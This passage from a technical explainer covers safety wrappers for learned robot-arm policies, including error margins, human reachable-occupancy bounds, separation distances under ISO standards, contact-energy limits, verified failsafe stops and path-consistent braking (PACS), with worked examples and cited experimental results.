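real clearance ≥ computed clearance − (e_track + e_model + e_camera + v·τ)

Here v is the obstacle's highest speed, and τ is the time from image capture to the moment being checked. For the stationary laptop, v is zero and the sum is 4.3 + 3 + 13 = 20.3 mm. The wrapper should require a computed clearance of 21 mm, plus an allowance for motion between samples. If the spheres around the arm extend at least 3 mm beyond its surface everywhere, they cover the model error, and the engineer can leave it out of the sum.

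Engineers often combine independent random errors by adding their squares and taking the square root, which gives 14 mm here. That is a fair estimate of how large the total error usually gets, but the total can exceed it because all three errors can point towards the laptop at once.

The guarantee holds only while every error stays within its bound. If someone knocks the camera 1 degree out of alignment, the mounting error grows from 8 to 26 mm, and the sum of all errors from 20 to 39 mm. A gripper with a computed clearance of 21 mm could then be almost 18 mm inside the laptop. The wrapper would not detect this, because it computes the clearance from the same shifted images. The errors will rarely all reach their limits in the same direction, so the arm might work for weeks before it hits anything.

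The wrapper can check whether some of the bounds hold while the robot runs. If the measured joint angles differ too much from the commanded ones, the tracking error has exceeded its limit and the arm should stop. The wrapper can detect a displaced camera only with an independent reference, such as a marker at a known position on the table.

### Unknown weight and friction

Some errors depend on properties that the robot hasn't measured. A full mug may slip, or it may make the motors lag more than an empty one would. In *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) test a learned policy's plan in a physics simulator before the robot runs it. In their example, one arm hands a box to another, and the box's weight and friction are unknown.

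The filter first simulates the whole motion using the best estimates of the box's weight and friction. From this run, it picks the moment when the box is closest to slipping and the moment when a motor is closest to its limit. It then recomputes a single time step at each of these moments for 2,304 combinations of weight and friction, which takes far less computation than 2,304 full simulations. It gives each result a risk score between 0 and 1 and averages the scores, weighted by how likely each combination is. If the average is too high, the robot can make a careful test movement to learn more about the box, or switch to a fallback plan, which the method doesn't specify.

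The average can be low even when there is a serious risk. If a tenth of the probability is on combinations that score 1 and the rest score 0.1, the average is only 0.19, although the robot has a one in ten chance of dropping the box. The recomputed steps also start from the best-guess motion, so they miss any effect a heavier box would have had earlier. Johansson and colleagues assume that the robot knows exactly where everything is at the start, and they tested their method only in simulation. The mug arm could use their method alongside a position margin, but not instead of one.

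### Everywhere a person could be

A person's reachable occupancy is all the space that the person could occupy in a time interval, given bounds on their speed and on the measurement error. For a joint such as the wrist, the calculation starts from the measured position y, surrounds it with a ball for the measurement error δ, and grows the ball at the highest possible speed:

R(t) = y ⊕ B(δ) ⊕ B(v_max·t)

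B(r) is a ball of radius r, and ⊕ is the Minkowski sum, used earlier to enlarge the laptop zone. The result has radius δ + v_max·t, and the software adds the thickness of the body part to this. Pereira and Althoff note in *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance* that the possible occupancy grows very fast because nobody knows how the person will move.

Schepp and colleagues' tool, SaRA, does this calculation for 14 body parts. For a forearm, it computes one ball around the elbow and one around the wrist, then encloses both in a capsule that also allows for the arm's thickness. It uses a single ball for each hand, each foot and the head. The calculation covers only the robot's delay plus its braking time, because the robot is meant to stop before anyone touches it.

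In their experiments with a six-joint arm, the delay was 10 milliseconds and braking took 187 milliseconds on average. They assumed a measurement error of 4 mm, a top speed of 2 metres per second and a hand radius of 205 mm. The ball around the hand therefore had a radius of

4 + 2,000 × 0.197 + 205 = 603 mm

The radius was almost 1.3 metres at the longest braking time, 528 milliseconds. A robot that brakes faster can therefore work much closer to people.

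SaRA has two other ways to bound where a person could be. The first uses the measured velocity and a limit on acceleration, which is 50 metres per second squared for a hand. If the hand starts at rest, this gives a smaller ball than the speed limit does for the first 78 milliseconds and a larger one after that. The second uses the length of the stretched arm or leg. Each of the three regions contains every position the person can reach, as long as its limits are right. The robot's motion therefore passes if, in each time interval, at least one of the regions doesn't touch the robot's occupancy.

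The robot's occupancy is also a set of capsules, which enclose its links throughout the planned motion and the stop that follows. Two capsules overlap when the distance between their central line segments is at most the sum of their radii, so the test is quick. Computing all three models of the person and testing them against the robot took at most 98 microseconds, about a tenth of the cycle time of a wrapper running a thousand times a second. If the test fails, the robot runs the stop it verified in the previous cycle.

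A person wearing motion-capture markers then walked slowly towards the arm, punched at its gripper, aimed a headbutt at it and moved a box next to it. The robot stopped in time in every experiment, and all markers stayed inside the predicted sets. The limits therefore suited those movements, but the tests did not rule out faster ones. A hand moving at 4 metres per second would travel 788 mm in 197 milliseconds, twice as far as the model allows. A wrapper that locates people with an ordinary camera would need a larger δ than the 4 mm that was enough for motion capture.

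### The protective separation distance

Factories usually apply the same reasoning with a single distance. Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot may move while people are nearby, but it must maintain at least the protective separation distance at all times, as *Perirobot space representation for HRI* (2023) explains. The usual formula adds six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

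Suppose the mug arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs another 0.1 seconds to stop. The values for C, Z_d and Z_r below are assumed for this example.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 2.0 × 0.2 s = 400 mm |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.1 s = 50 mm |
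| S_s | Braking distance of the robot | 0.5²/(2 × 5) = 25 mm |
| C | Intrusion distance: how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 100 mm |
| Z_d | Error in the measured position of the person | 50 mm |
| Z_r | Error in the position of the robot | 5 mm |
| S | Protective separation distance | 630 mm |

The person's movement makes up almost two thirds of the total distance. If the arm moves at 1.5 metres per second instead, it needs 0.3 seconds to brake, and the distance grows to 1.33 metres. Each tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.25 metres at the lower speed, so the extra space a slow camera system requires can outweigh the time a fast arm saves.

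The formula assumes that the person and the robot head straight for each other. SaRA's test uses the planned trajectory, so it can allow an arm to be within 630 mm of a hand if the arm is moving away. But the test needs the position of every body part, while the formula needs only a simple scanner that detects the nearest object.

### The standards since 2025

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in Part 1 and the application and robot cell in Part 2. *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO/TS 15066, 2016) added requirements and guidance for robots that share a space with workers.

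ISO revised both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025. According to The Robot Report, the revision consolidates the requirements for collaborative applications that used to be in ISO/TS 15066. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, lists three types of collaboration that moved into part 2: hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The contents list of the new part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), includes sections on designing collaborative applications and on minimum distances.

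ISO's catalogue still lists the older ISO/TS 15066 as current, with a note that it is to be revised, and describes the new part 2 of ISO 10218 as complementing it. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, dates the decision to revise ISO/TS 15066 to June 2025 but marks the project for a successor as abandoned. A company installing an industrial robot today should therefore start from ISO 10218:2025 and treat ISO/TS 15066 as a supplement.

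A third standard, ISO 13855, applies to machinery in general and covers how far a safeguard such as a light curtain must be from a hazard, given how fast people approach. The intrusion distance in the formula above comes from this standard. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) also takes its speed limit of 2 metres per second from ISO 13855. Another common assumption is a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, which would shorten the example distance to 550 mm.

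ISO/TS 15066 covers only industrial robots, so it doesn't apply to the mug arm if the arm works in a home kitchen. ISO adds that the specification's principles can still be useful elsewhere.

### Allowing gentle contact

Keeping half a metre away makes some tasks impossible, such as handing somebody a mug. Power and force limiting permits contact as long as it is too weak to cause injury. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) offers both options in a safety wrapper based on SaRA. The robot either stops before an imminent collision or, under power and force limiting, slows to 5 mm per second before any contact. With either option, it slows only when the predicted sets show that a collision is possible.

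At 5 mm per second, a handover is slow. A less restrictive rule limits the robot's kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is the effective mass, meaning the moving mass a person would feel at the point of contact. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses limits of 0.49 joules for a hand, 1.30 for a lower arm, 1.50 for an upper arm and 1.60 for the chest. The paper's factory robot reached at most 0.295 joules in the zone where it slows down for people. If the mug arm's effective mass is 3 kg, its kinetic energy is 0.375 joules at half a metre per second, which is below all four limits. At 1 metre per second it is 1.5 joules, about three times the limit for a hand.

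To apply such a limit, the wrapper must calculate how fast the robot could be moving at contact as well as where contact could happen. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) therefore computes both the reachable occupancy and a reachable velocity, which contains every velocity that any point on the robot or the person could have in the time interval. Liu and Althoff instead check contact forces, using a model of the robot and the person coupled together, and allow a motion only if all possible forces stay within the limits.

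The factory robot's comparison applies only to blunt contact with a body part that is free to move away. It doesn't cover a hand trapped between the gripper and the table, or contact with a sharp edge, which can injure a hand at a much lower energy. Low contact energy also doesn't prevent burns if the mug is full of hot coffee. In that case, the engineer should keep the separation distance or forbid the robot from carrying the mug near people.

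### Margins that grow as a camera result ages

The term v·τ covers how far an obstacle may have moved since the last image. But a wrapper may also choose its margin according to what the obstacle is, and that information can also be out of date. If a vision-language model takes half a second to classify an object as a box or a hand, a hand can replace a box before the result arrives.

The simplest options are to believe the latest label until a new one arrives, or to treat every object as a person. The first can leave the margin too small when a hand appears, and the second can block the arm permanently when somebody leaves a box in its way. A compromise is to let the estimated probability p that the object is a person drift towards a cautious value p₀ as the label ages:

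p(τ) = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)·e^(−τ/T)

margin(τ) = m_object + p(τ)·(m_person − m_object)

Here p₁ is the probability just after the last label, and T sets how quickly that label's influence fades. For example, the margins might be 20 mm for an object and 100 mm for a person, with p₁ = 0.1 after the label "box", p₀ = 0.7 and T = 1 second. The margin is then 28 mm when the label is fresh, 47 mm after half a second and 70 mm after two seconds.

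The label's age has to be counted from when the camera took the image. A wrapper that starts the clock when the label arrives leaves out the time the model took to produce it, so its margin is too small. The rule also doesn't replace v·τ, because a hand can travel a metre in half a second, while the rule's margin grows by only 19 mm.

As of August 2026, the evidence for such a rule is preliminary and comes mostly from simulations, some of which model the tool as a moving point, and from a few runs on one small arm. In simulations where a box stayed in the way, the robot delivered objects when it used the rule but delivered none when it treated everything as a person. When the obstacle soon left, treating everything as a person was safer. There were too few physical runs to compare how often each rule fails.

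### Worst-case and probabilistic margins

The reachable occupancy allows for a hand that suddenly moves at 2 metres per second in any direction, although most hands near a robot don't move like that. Thumm and colleagues try to shrink this space by learning how people usually move. Their network uses the last 50 camera poses to predict the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds, with an uncertainty σ for each position.

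The researchers correct this uncertainty with a conformal buffer, as CROWS does for learned swept volumes, so the guarantee again depends on new movements resembling the recorded ones. For each joint and each moment, they divide each actual error by its predicted σ and choose α so that 99.99 percent of these ratios fall below it. When the robot runs, a sphere of radius α·σ surrounds every predicted joint position, replacing the ball that SaRA would grow at top speed.

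They compared several versions on a public dataset of human movement:

| Method | Median volume | 95th percentile of volume | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth at 2 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 3.244 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one α for the whole prediction | 0.413 m³ | 6.352 m³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Conformal, separate α for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 0.651 m³ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
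| Predicted uncertainty without correction | 0.011 m³ | 0.174 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

With separate values of α, the spheres' median volume is 7.6 times smaller than with growth at top speed, so they are about half as wide. The bound on their failure rate is just below the one in a million per hour that collaborative robots commonly have to meet. The uncorrected version fails badly, which is strong evidence that a wrapper shouldn't use a network's own uncertainty as a margin.

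To get these bounds, the researchers first found that the prediction failed in 1.3 percent of cases, meaning that at least one joint left its sphere at some moment. Most of these errors would be harmless because the robot is somewhere else, so the researchers replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm. They found four collisions that the safety check had not prevented. The figure in the table is an upper limit at 99.999 percent confidence.

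The bound depends heavily on the chosen scenario, in which the person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes of each hour. If somebody worked beside the mug arm for the full hour and the risk rose in proportion, the bound would be 26 times higher, far above the limit. The researchers also removed recordings in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres per second, so the results don't show how either kind of margin would perform with a person who moves faster than the standard assumes.

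A worst-case margin fails only if one of its stated limits is wrong, and an engineer can examine each limit. A probabilistic margin can also fail when every component works as intended, and its failure rate may change when the people or the task change. Thumm and colleagues add a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, but in their test it removed only 2 of 436 prediction failures. They also say a low failure rate isn't enough for certification, because the standard also requires protection against hardware and software faults, and their system has no redundant hardware.

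## Keeping a verified stop ready at every moment

The protective separation distance from a person includes the robot's braking distance. The wrapper also needs to allow for braking distance around a fixed zone, because a moving arm can pass every test described so far and still be too close to stop before entering the zone.

### A clear step that leads into the zone

Suppose the mug arm's gripper, treated as a point, moves left towards the laptop zone at 1 metre per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a = 0.10 metres to stop. The policy proposes a step from y = −0.08 to y = 0.02 metres. The zone begins at y = 0.10, so the step ends 0.08 metres short of it. Both the waypoint test and a continuous check pass, because the step itself is free of collisions.

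After the step, the gripper is 0.08 metres from the zone but needs 0.10 metres to stop. Even if the wrapper brakes at full strength, the gripper enters the zone at 0.45 metres per second and stops 0.02 metres inside. At the start of the step, the gripper was 0.18 metres from the zone and could have stopped with 0.08 metres to spare, so the wrapper should have refused the step.

Checking the whole chunk instead of one step leaves the same problem at the end of the chunk, where the gripper may still be moving. Checking further ahead helps only if the checked motion ends with the robot at rest.

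### The step-plus-stop check

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, attach a complete braking motion to every step and verify the two together. If both pass, the robot runs the step and the wrapper stores the braking motion. If either fails, the robot runs the most recently stored braking motion. This is called a failsafe trajectory, which the wrapper has verified in advance and which ends in a safe state.

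```
stop = stand_still                      # the arm starts at rest

every control cycle:
    step     = next part of the policy's motion
    new_stop = braking motion from the end of step
    if step and new_stop are both clear:
        run(step)
        stop = new_stop
    else:
        run(next part of stop)
```

Suppose the gripper in the example is at y = −0.18 and the policy proposes moving to −0.08. A stop from there would end at 0.02, so the step passes. The next step would take the gripper to 0.02, and a stop from there would end at 0.12, which is inside the zone. The wrapper rejects this step and runs the stored stop. The gripper brakes from −0.08 and comes to rest at 0.02, 8 cm in front of the laptop.

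Shorter cycles waste less of this space. Thumm and Althoff's policy chooses a new goal for the joints every 200 milliseconds, but their wrapper repeats the check every 4 milliseconds. At 1 metre per second, the gripper moves 4 millimetres in that time, so the mug arm would start braking at most 4 millimetres earlier than necessary. The check took 0.5 milliseconds on average. As in SaRA, the wrapper runs each check during the preceding cycle.

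While the arm brakes, the wrapper keeps testing new steps from the policy. As soon as a step and the stop that would follow it both pass, the arm returns to the policy's motion. Many interventions therefore slow the arm without bringing it to rest.

The stop can be harsher than ordinary motion. Thumm and Althoff limit the joints to an acceleration of 2 radians per second squared when they follow the policy, but allow 10 for the stop. They also limit the jerk, the rate at which the acceleration changes, to 15 and 400 radians per second cubed respectively. For a joint turning at a steady speed ω, with acceleration limit a and jerk limit j, the stopping time and angle are

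T = ω/a + a/j and angle = ωT/2

as long as the joint is fast enough to reach its full deceleration. At the top speed of 2 radians per second, the harsh limits stop a joint in 0.225 seconds and 13 degrees. The gentle limits would need 1.13 seconds and 65 degrees. If only the base of the simplified arm turns, with the gripper 0.82 metres from its axis, the gripper travels 18 cm in the first case and 93 cm in the second. A person walking at 2 metres per second would cover 0.45 or 2.27 metres in the meantime.

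### Why the next stop always exists

The proof shows by induction that at the start of every cycle, the wrapper has a verified braking motion that begins in the arm's current state.

The claim holds at the start, because the arm is at rest in a safe place and its stop is to stay there. Suppose it holds at the start of some cycle. If the new step and its stop both pass the check, the arm runs the step and arrives where the new stop begins. If either fails, the arm runs the next part of the stored stop, and the remainder of that stop begins where the arm now is. Either way, the claim holds at the start of the next cycle. The arm therefore runs only verified motions, whatever motion the policy outputs.

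A moving person complicates this, because the wrapper verified the stored stop using an older measurement of the person. The stop is still valid because the wrapper checked it against all the space the person could occupy at any time until the robot stands still. A newer measurement can only shrink that space, unless the person has moved faster than the assumed limit.

The proof assumes that the robot starts in a safe state, so an engineer shouldn't switch the wrapper on while the arm is already moving towards the laptop. It also assumes that the bounds are correct. Thumm and Althoff assume that no human joint moves faster than 2 metres per second, that measurement errors stay within a known limit and that the arm follows its planned trajectory exactly; they cite other work for adding a tracking error. The braking model matters just as much. If a heavy load reduces the mug arm's braking from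 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the gripper needs 12.5 cm instead of 10 cm to stop from 1 metre per second, and a verified stop can end 2.5 cm inside the zone.

The state at the end of the stop also has to be safe. For a robot arm near people, Thumm and Althoff accept a complete standstill as safe, even if somebody then walks into the arm. They promise only that the robot will be standing still if somebody touches it.

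The tests used a simulated six-joint arm and a recording of a person who walks up to a table and works there with a wrench. A policy that learned to reach random goals without the wrapper had a dangerous collision in about 20 percent of runs. With the wrapper it had none, and both versions reached the goal in about 65 percent of runs. About 10 percent of the runs with the wrapper ended when the simulated person walked into the stationary arm. Another 25 percent ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way to the goal.

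In a second experiment, the person always blocked the shortest path. The policy without the wrapper still collided in about a quarter of runs late in training and never learned to get past the person. The policy trained with the wrapper learned to go around. Collisions end a training run early, so the wrapper probably helped by giving the policy longer runs to learn from.

These results come from a single recording, which the researchers varied by shifting the person up to 20 cm and starting the movement up to a second later. The full check covered only the person. The software checked only the goal configuration of each action against the table, so the arm could in principle have hit the table on the way. For the mug arm, the full check should cover the laptop zone as well as the person.

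### Testing the stop in a physics simulator

*Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021) had already used a similar scheme for fixed obstacles and for several arms under one controller. Every 0.1 seconds, the policy outputs one number per joint. The software converts each number into an acceleration that still lets the joint stay within its limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk. It then adds the fastest possible braking motion and runs the sequence in a physics simulator before the robot moves. If the simulated robot comes within 1 cm of an obstacle or another arm, the real robot performs the braking motion from an earlier cycle.

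The simulator also calculates the torque on each joint, so the wrapper can reject motions that would overload a motor. With the torque limit lowered by 40 percent, a simulated industrial arm exceeded the limit in 52.3 percent of runs when the wrapper checked only for collisions, and in none when it also checked torque. The arm reached 8.20 targets per run with the torque check and 8.90 without it.

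Kiemel and Kröger also tested a two-armed humanoid robot that had to touch as many targets as possible in eight seconds:

| Policy | Targets reached | Runs with a collision | Decisions replaced by braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and run without the wrapper | 18.57 | 64.8% | none |
| Trained without, run with the wrapper | 14.86 | 0% | 23.0% |
| Trained and run with the wrapper | 16.08 | 0% | 9.1% |
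| As above, rewarded for planned instead of measured motion | 17.60 | 0% | 7.0% |

A policy trained with the wrapper learns to avoid actions that trigger a stop, which recovers about a third of the lost targets. Basing the reward on planned motion recovers about another two fifths. An imitation policy trained on existing demonstrations has no chance to learn to avoid stops.

The distance test samples the motion every 10 milliseconds. By the half-gap rule, a 1 cm margin covers the motion between samples only if the two bodies together travel less than 2 cm in that time, so they must approach each other at less than 2 metres per second. The margin also has to cover tracking error. The smallest distance measured in the experiments was 1.9 mm, so motion between samples and tracking error together used up as much as four fifths of the margin. A larger margin or a continuous check would be safer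 for faster arms.

The method ran fast enough for the single industrial arm and the two-armed humanoid, but for a four-armed robot with 33 joints, the collision and torque checks for eight seconds of motion took up to 12.9 seconds. In a test on a real Kuka arm, the researchers turned a monitor after training so that it blocked a target, and the arm braked in front of the monitor. They assume that the positions and shapes of all obstacles are known and that the obstacles don't move by themselves.

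### Braking along the path

Kiemel and Kröger's policy outputs only the next accelerations, so their arm has no planned path beyond them to follow while it brakes. A policy that outputs chunks of actions provides a longer path, and the arm can brake along it. This is called path-consistent braking, and Thumm and Althoff also use it for their stops.

Suppose the shoulder of the simplified arm turns at 2 radians per second and the elbow at 1, and each can brake at 10 radians per second squared. If both brake as hard as they can, the shoulder stops after 0.2 seconds and 0.20 radians, and the elbow after 0.1 seconds and 0.05 radians. On the planned path, the elbow turns half as far as the shoulder, so it should have turned 0.10 radians. The missing 0.05 radians leave the gripper about 28 mm off the path. If the elbow brakes at only 5 radians per second squared, both joints stop together, the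 gripper stays on the path, and the arm still stops in 0.2 seconds.

In general, the software writes the path as q(s), where s measures progress along it, and slows s down. The joint speeds and accelerations are

q̇ = q′(s)·ṡ and q̈ = q′(s)·s̈ + q″(s)·ṡ²

Braking means bringing ṡ to zero as fast as the limits on q̈ allow. The last term is the acceleration the joints need to follow a bend in the path. In a tight bend, this can leave less acceleration available for braking, so a path-consistent stop can take longer than one that lets the arm leave the path.

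Slowing down changes when the arm reaches each point on its path, but not the path itself. So if a continuous check has cleared the path up to the point where the arm would come to rest, the stop also avoids every fixed zone. Only moving obstacles require a new test, because of the changed timing.

### PACS

Römer and colleagues used this idea to build PACS (path-consistent safety filtering), a wrapper for diffusion policies and vision-language-action models. Diffusion policies are imitation policies that turn random noise into an action chunk over several steps. Earlier path-consistent wrappers accepted only one goal at a time and planned for the arm to stop there. With a chunk of many small actions, the arm would have to either stop at every waypoint or skip some and lose detail.

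From the waypoints q̂₀ to q̂ₕ of a chunk, PACS calculates the fastest trajectory that passes through all of them:

minimise tₕ, subject to q(tₖ) = q̂ₖ for every waypoint k, and to the limits on joint position, speed, acceleration and jerk

This takes about 5 milliseconds per chunk. In the hardware experiments, the robot ran six 33-millisecond actions from each chunk. The limits were 10 radians per second squared for acceleration and 400 radians per second cubed for jerk.

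A thousand times a second, the wrapper adds a stop along the same path to the next piece of this trajectory and checks both against the reachable occupancies that SaRA computes. If the check passes, the robot runs the next piece; otherwise, it brakes along the path. The robot speeds up again on the same path when the obstacle moves away. Each cycle takes 0.20 milliseconds on average.

The policy also has to cope with being slowed down. On their real robot, Römer and colleagues therefore give the policy camera images and joint angles but no speeds. If the input included speed, the input from a slow robot in the middle of a reach would be unlike anything in the demonstrations. Without speed, the policy receives much the same input as in an ordinary run, only later.

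#### Simulated tasks

The researchers used three tasks from the robomimic benchmark: lifting a cube, moving a can, and placing a square nut on a peg. They added a ball that moved across the table in fixed patterns. The table gives the success rate in 100 runs per task:

| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no wrapper | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
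| PACS trajectories, braking switched off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Control barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| One action at a time, no contact allowed | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| One action at a time, gentle contact allowed | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

PACS did about as well with braking as without it, but the average had already fallen from 0.91 to 0.70 when the researchers replaced the original controller. Römer and colleagues attribute the drop in the square task mainly to small errors in converting gripper movements into joint angles. The original controller also ran more actions from each chunk and spent less time on each, which may have contributed. Planning through the whole chunk instead of one action at a time raised the average by 28 percentage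 points.

The control barrier function, which steers the robot away from obstacles instead of slowing it down, had a success rate of only 0.04. This result comes from one implementation on one set of tasks, so it may not be typical of the method.

#### Tasks with a real robot

A Franka arm then worked near people in three tasks. In the first, it sorted red blocks into a box while a person took away the green ones, and contact was forbidden. In the second, it took blocks from a moving hand. In the third, it brought food on a fork to the mouth of a printed face, with an energy limit of only 0.001 joules because the fork could hit an eye. Each row summarises 30 runs with the wrapper and 30 without:

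| Task and policy | Success without PACS | Success with PACS | Time in violation without PACS | Time in violation with PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 0.77 | 0.80 | 67% | 0% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 1.00 | 0.97 | 32% | 0% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 0.77 | 0.80 | 41% | 0% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 0.63 | 0.63 | 85% | 0% |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.80 | 56% | 0% |

Every run without the wrapper contained at least one violation, meaning that the robot exceeded the energy limit while contact was possible, given everywhere the person could have moved. The robot didn't necessarily hit anyone. PACS enforces the same condition that the violation count checks, so its zero violations confirm that the software works but don't test whether the condition is the right one.

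Römer and colleagues set out to show that the success rate stays within 5 percentage points of the unprotected policy's. The averages differ by 1 point, but with 120 runs with each policy, the true difference could be about 10 points in either direction.

The clearest result is on the sorting task, where PACS succeeded in 24 runs (80%) and the control barrier function in 13 (43%). This gap is too large to put down to chance. Successful runs with PACS were also slightly faster on average, at 32.6 seconds compared with 35.8.

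The researchers argue that leaving the path puts the policy in situations it wasn't trained on, where its next chunk of actions can lead even farther from familiar positions. To support this, they plotted the gripper's paths from randomly chosen runs over the region the demonstrations covered. PACS slowed the gripper inside that region, while the control barrier function often pushed it out, and the policy struggled to return.

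The plots fit the explanation but don't prove it. A stricter test would be to retrain the policy on demonstrations recorded with the control barrier function on. If the explanation is right, most of the gap should disappear.

With nobody in the workspace, PACS completed a simplified sorting task in 21.7 seconds, compared with 25.2 seconds for the ordinary controller, at the same success rate. PACS was faster because it planned a smooth trajectory through the waypoints instead of sending them to the motors at a fixed rate.

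### Slowing down instead of stopping

Where gentle contact is acceptable, the robot doesn't always have to stop. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* keeps the step-plus-stop check but changes the condition for passing it. For every short interval, every link of the robot and every part of the body, one of three things must be true:

- The link and the body part can't touch.
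- They can touch, but the body part is free to move away, and the link's kinetic energy is below the limit for free contact.
- The link could trap the body part, and its kinetic energy is below the lower limit for clamping.

The distinction matters most for sharp tools. If the gripper has an edge, the framework allows 0.375 joules against a free hand but only 0.02 joules against a trapped one. With the effective mass of 3 kg assumed earlier for the mug arm, those limits correspond to speeds of 0.5 metres per second in free space and 0.12 metres per second when the hand could be caught against the table.

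The wrapper can rule out clamping if the person's reachable occupancy does not touch the table or any other fixed surface, if the gap between the robot and the surface stays wider than the body part, or if every point of the link is moving away from the surface. It has to check every point, not just the closest one, because one end of a turning link can approach the table while the other moves away.

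To measure the benefit, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and replayed the recordings next to a simulated robot. They measured how much of its trajectory the robot completed, as a percentage of what an unprotected robot would have completed. A robot that stopped whenever somebody came within 1.17 metres of its base completed 6.8 percent. The robot completed 59.2 percent under the contact-free step-plus-stop check and 92.6 percent under the new version with a blunt tool. The latter figure fell to 82.3 percent if the wrapper treated every contact as clamping.

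The people in the recordings worked beside a stationary robot, so they couldn't react to its motion. A trial with a moving robot gave similar results, at 93.7 percent with contact allowed and 55.9 percent without. The energy limits assume that the person doesn't make the impact worse by actively moving into the robot, so an impact can exceed them if somebody swings an arm into the gripper.

### Stuck in front of the laptop

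Path-consistent braking works well if the obstacle will move away, as a hand over the table usually does. The laptop stays where it is, so the mug arm brakes in front of the zone and keeps waiting. Because the camera images and joint angles don't change, the policy proposes the same movement to the left again. A diffusion policy starts from random noise, so it may eventually produce a chunk that leads around the laptop, but this could take a very long time if no demonstration contains such a detour.

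PACS has no remedy for this. In the first version of the paper, Römer and colleagues explain that the policy could plan around a forbidden region only if it received a description of that region as input. They say the method is designed for moving obstacles, and leave fixed and rarely moving ones to future work on replanning.

Even if the robot doesn't get stuck, frequent stops wear out the hardware, annoy people nearby and waste time because the robot has to accelerate again. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) found that penalizing every stop during training was hard to tune. In one task, a penalty of 0.01 made no difference, while at 0.1 the policy avoided stops above all else and performed far worse. The researchers instead check the policy's entire action, followed by a stop, before the robot begins it. If the check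 fails, the software tries random actions until one passes. The ordinary check still runs in every cycle, so a poor replacement can waste time but can't make the robot unsafe.

### Stop categories

Industrial robots already have several built-in ways to stop, and not all of them keep the arm on its path. The standard IEC 60204-1 divides them into three categories. The uses in the table are those that Universal Robots, a manufacturer of collaborative arms, gives for its own robots:

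| Category | Motor power | Path | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | The arm may leave it | Exceeded safety limits and faults |
| 1 | Cut once the arm stands still | The arm stays on it | Emergency stop |
| 2 | Stays on | The arm stays on it | Safeguard stop |

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop. The arm can therefore drift off its path, like the simplified arm whose elbow stopped too early. The robot maker ABB states in its IRC5 controller manual that such a stop takes the least time and distance but puts heavy stress on the mechanics and leaves the arm in an uncontrolled position.

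Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* notes that a joint keeps turning through its own inertia after the power is cut, so mechanical brakes have to engage at the moment of the cut. Without brakes, gravity would also make an arm's raised forearm fall.

The wrapper's failsafe trajectory resembles a category 2 stop. The motors need power to keep the arm on the verified path, and they stay powered after the arm stops so that it can continue when the way is clear. The proof would also hold for a category 1 stop if the robot's own controller braked at least as hard as the wrapper's model assumes.

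The proof doesn't cover a category 0 stop, in which the robot's controller cuts the power immediately and the wrapper's verified stop never runs. Suppose a sensor failure triggers a category 0 stop while the gripper is passing 15 mm from the laptop zone. If the gripper drifts 28 mm off its path, as in the earlier example, it can end up 13 mm inside the zone. To cover this case, an engineer has to measure how far the arm can drift in a category 0 stop and either add that distance to the margin or verify the uncontrolled stop as well.

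### When a stop is not safe

The induction proof requires the fallback plan to end in a state where the robot can safely remain, which Thumm, Pelat and Althoff call an invariably safe state. For an arm on a table, this is usually a standstill, but other machines need a different state.

A fallback plan has to end somewhere the robot can safely stay. A drone falls if it cuts its motors and can hover only until its battery runs down, so its plan has to end with a landing on clear ground, and it needs enough charge to get there. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway avoids the vehicle in front but may be hit from behind, so its plan has to lead to a place such as the hard shoulder, and the wrapper has to verify the lane changes on the way.

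Even for the mug arm, a stop can be unsafe because of what the arm is carrying. If it carries the mug on a tray, the mug starts to slide when the tray brakes harder than μg, the coefficient of friction times the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.3, the limit is 2.9 metres per second squared, well below the 5 that the wrapper assumes. Gentler braking would keep the mug in place, but stopping from 1 metre per second would then take 17 cm instead of 10, and the wrapper has to use the longer distance in its check. A load can also fall if the stop cuts power to the gripper. A vacuum gripper with an electric pump would drop a box onto the laptop, even though the arm and the box had stayed above the zone until then.

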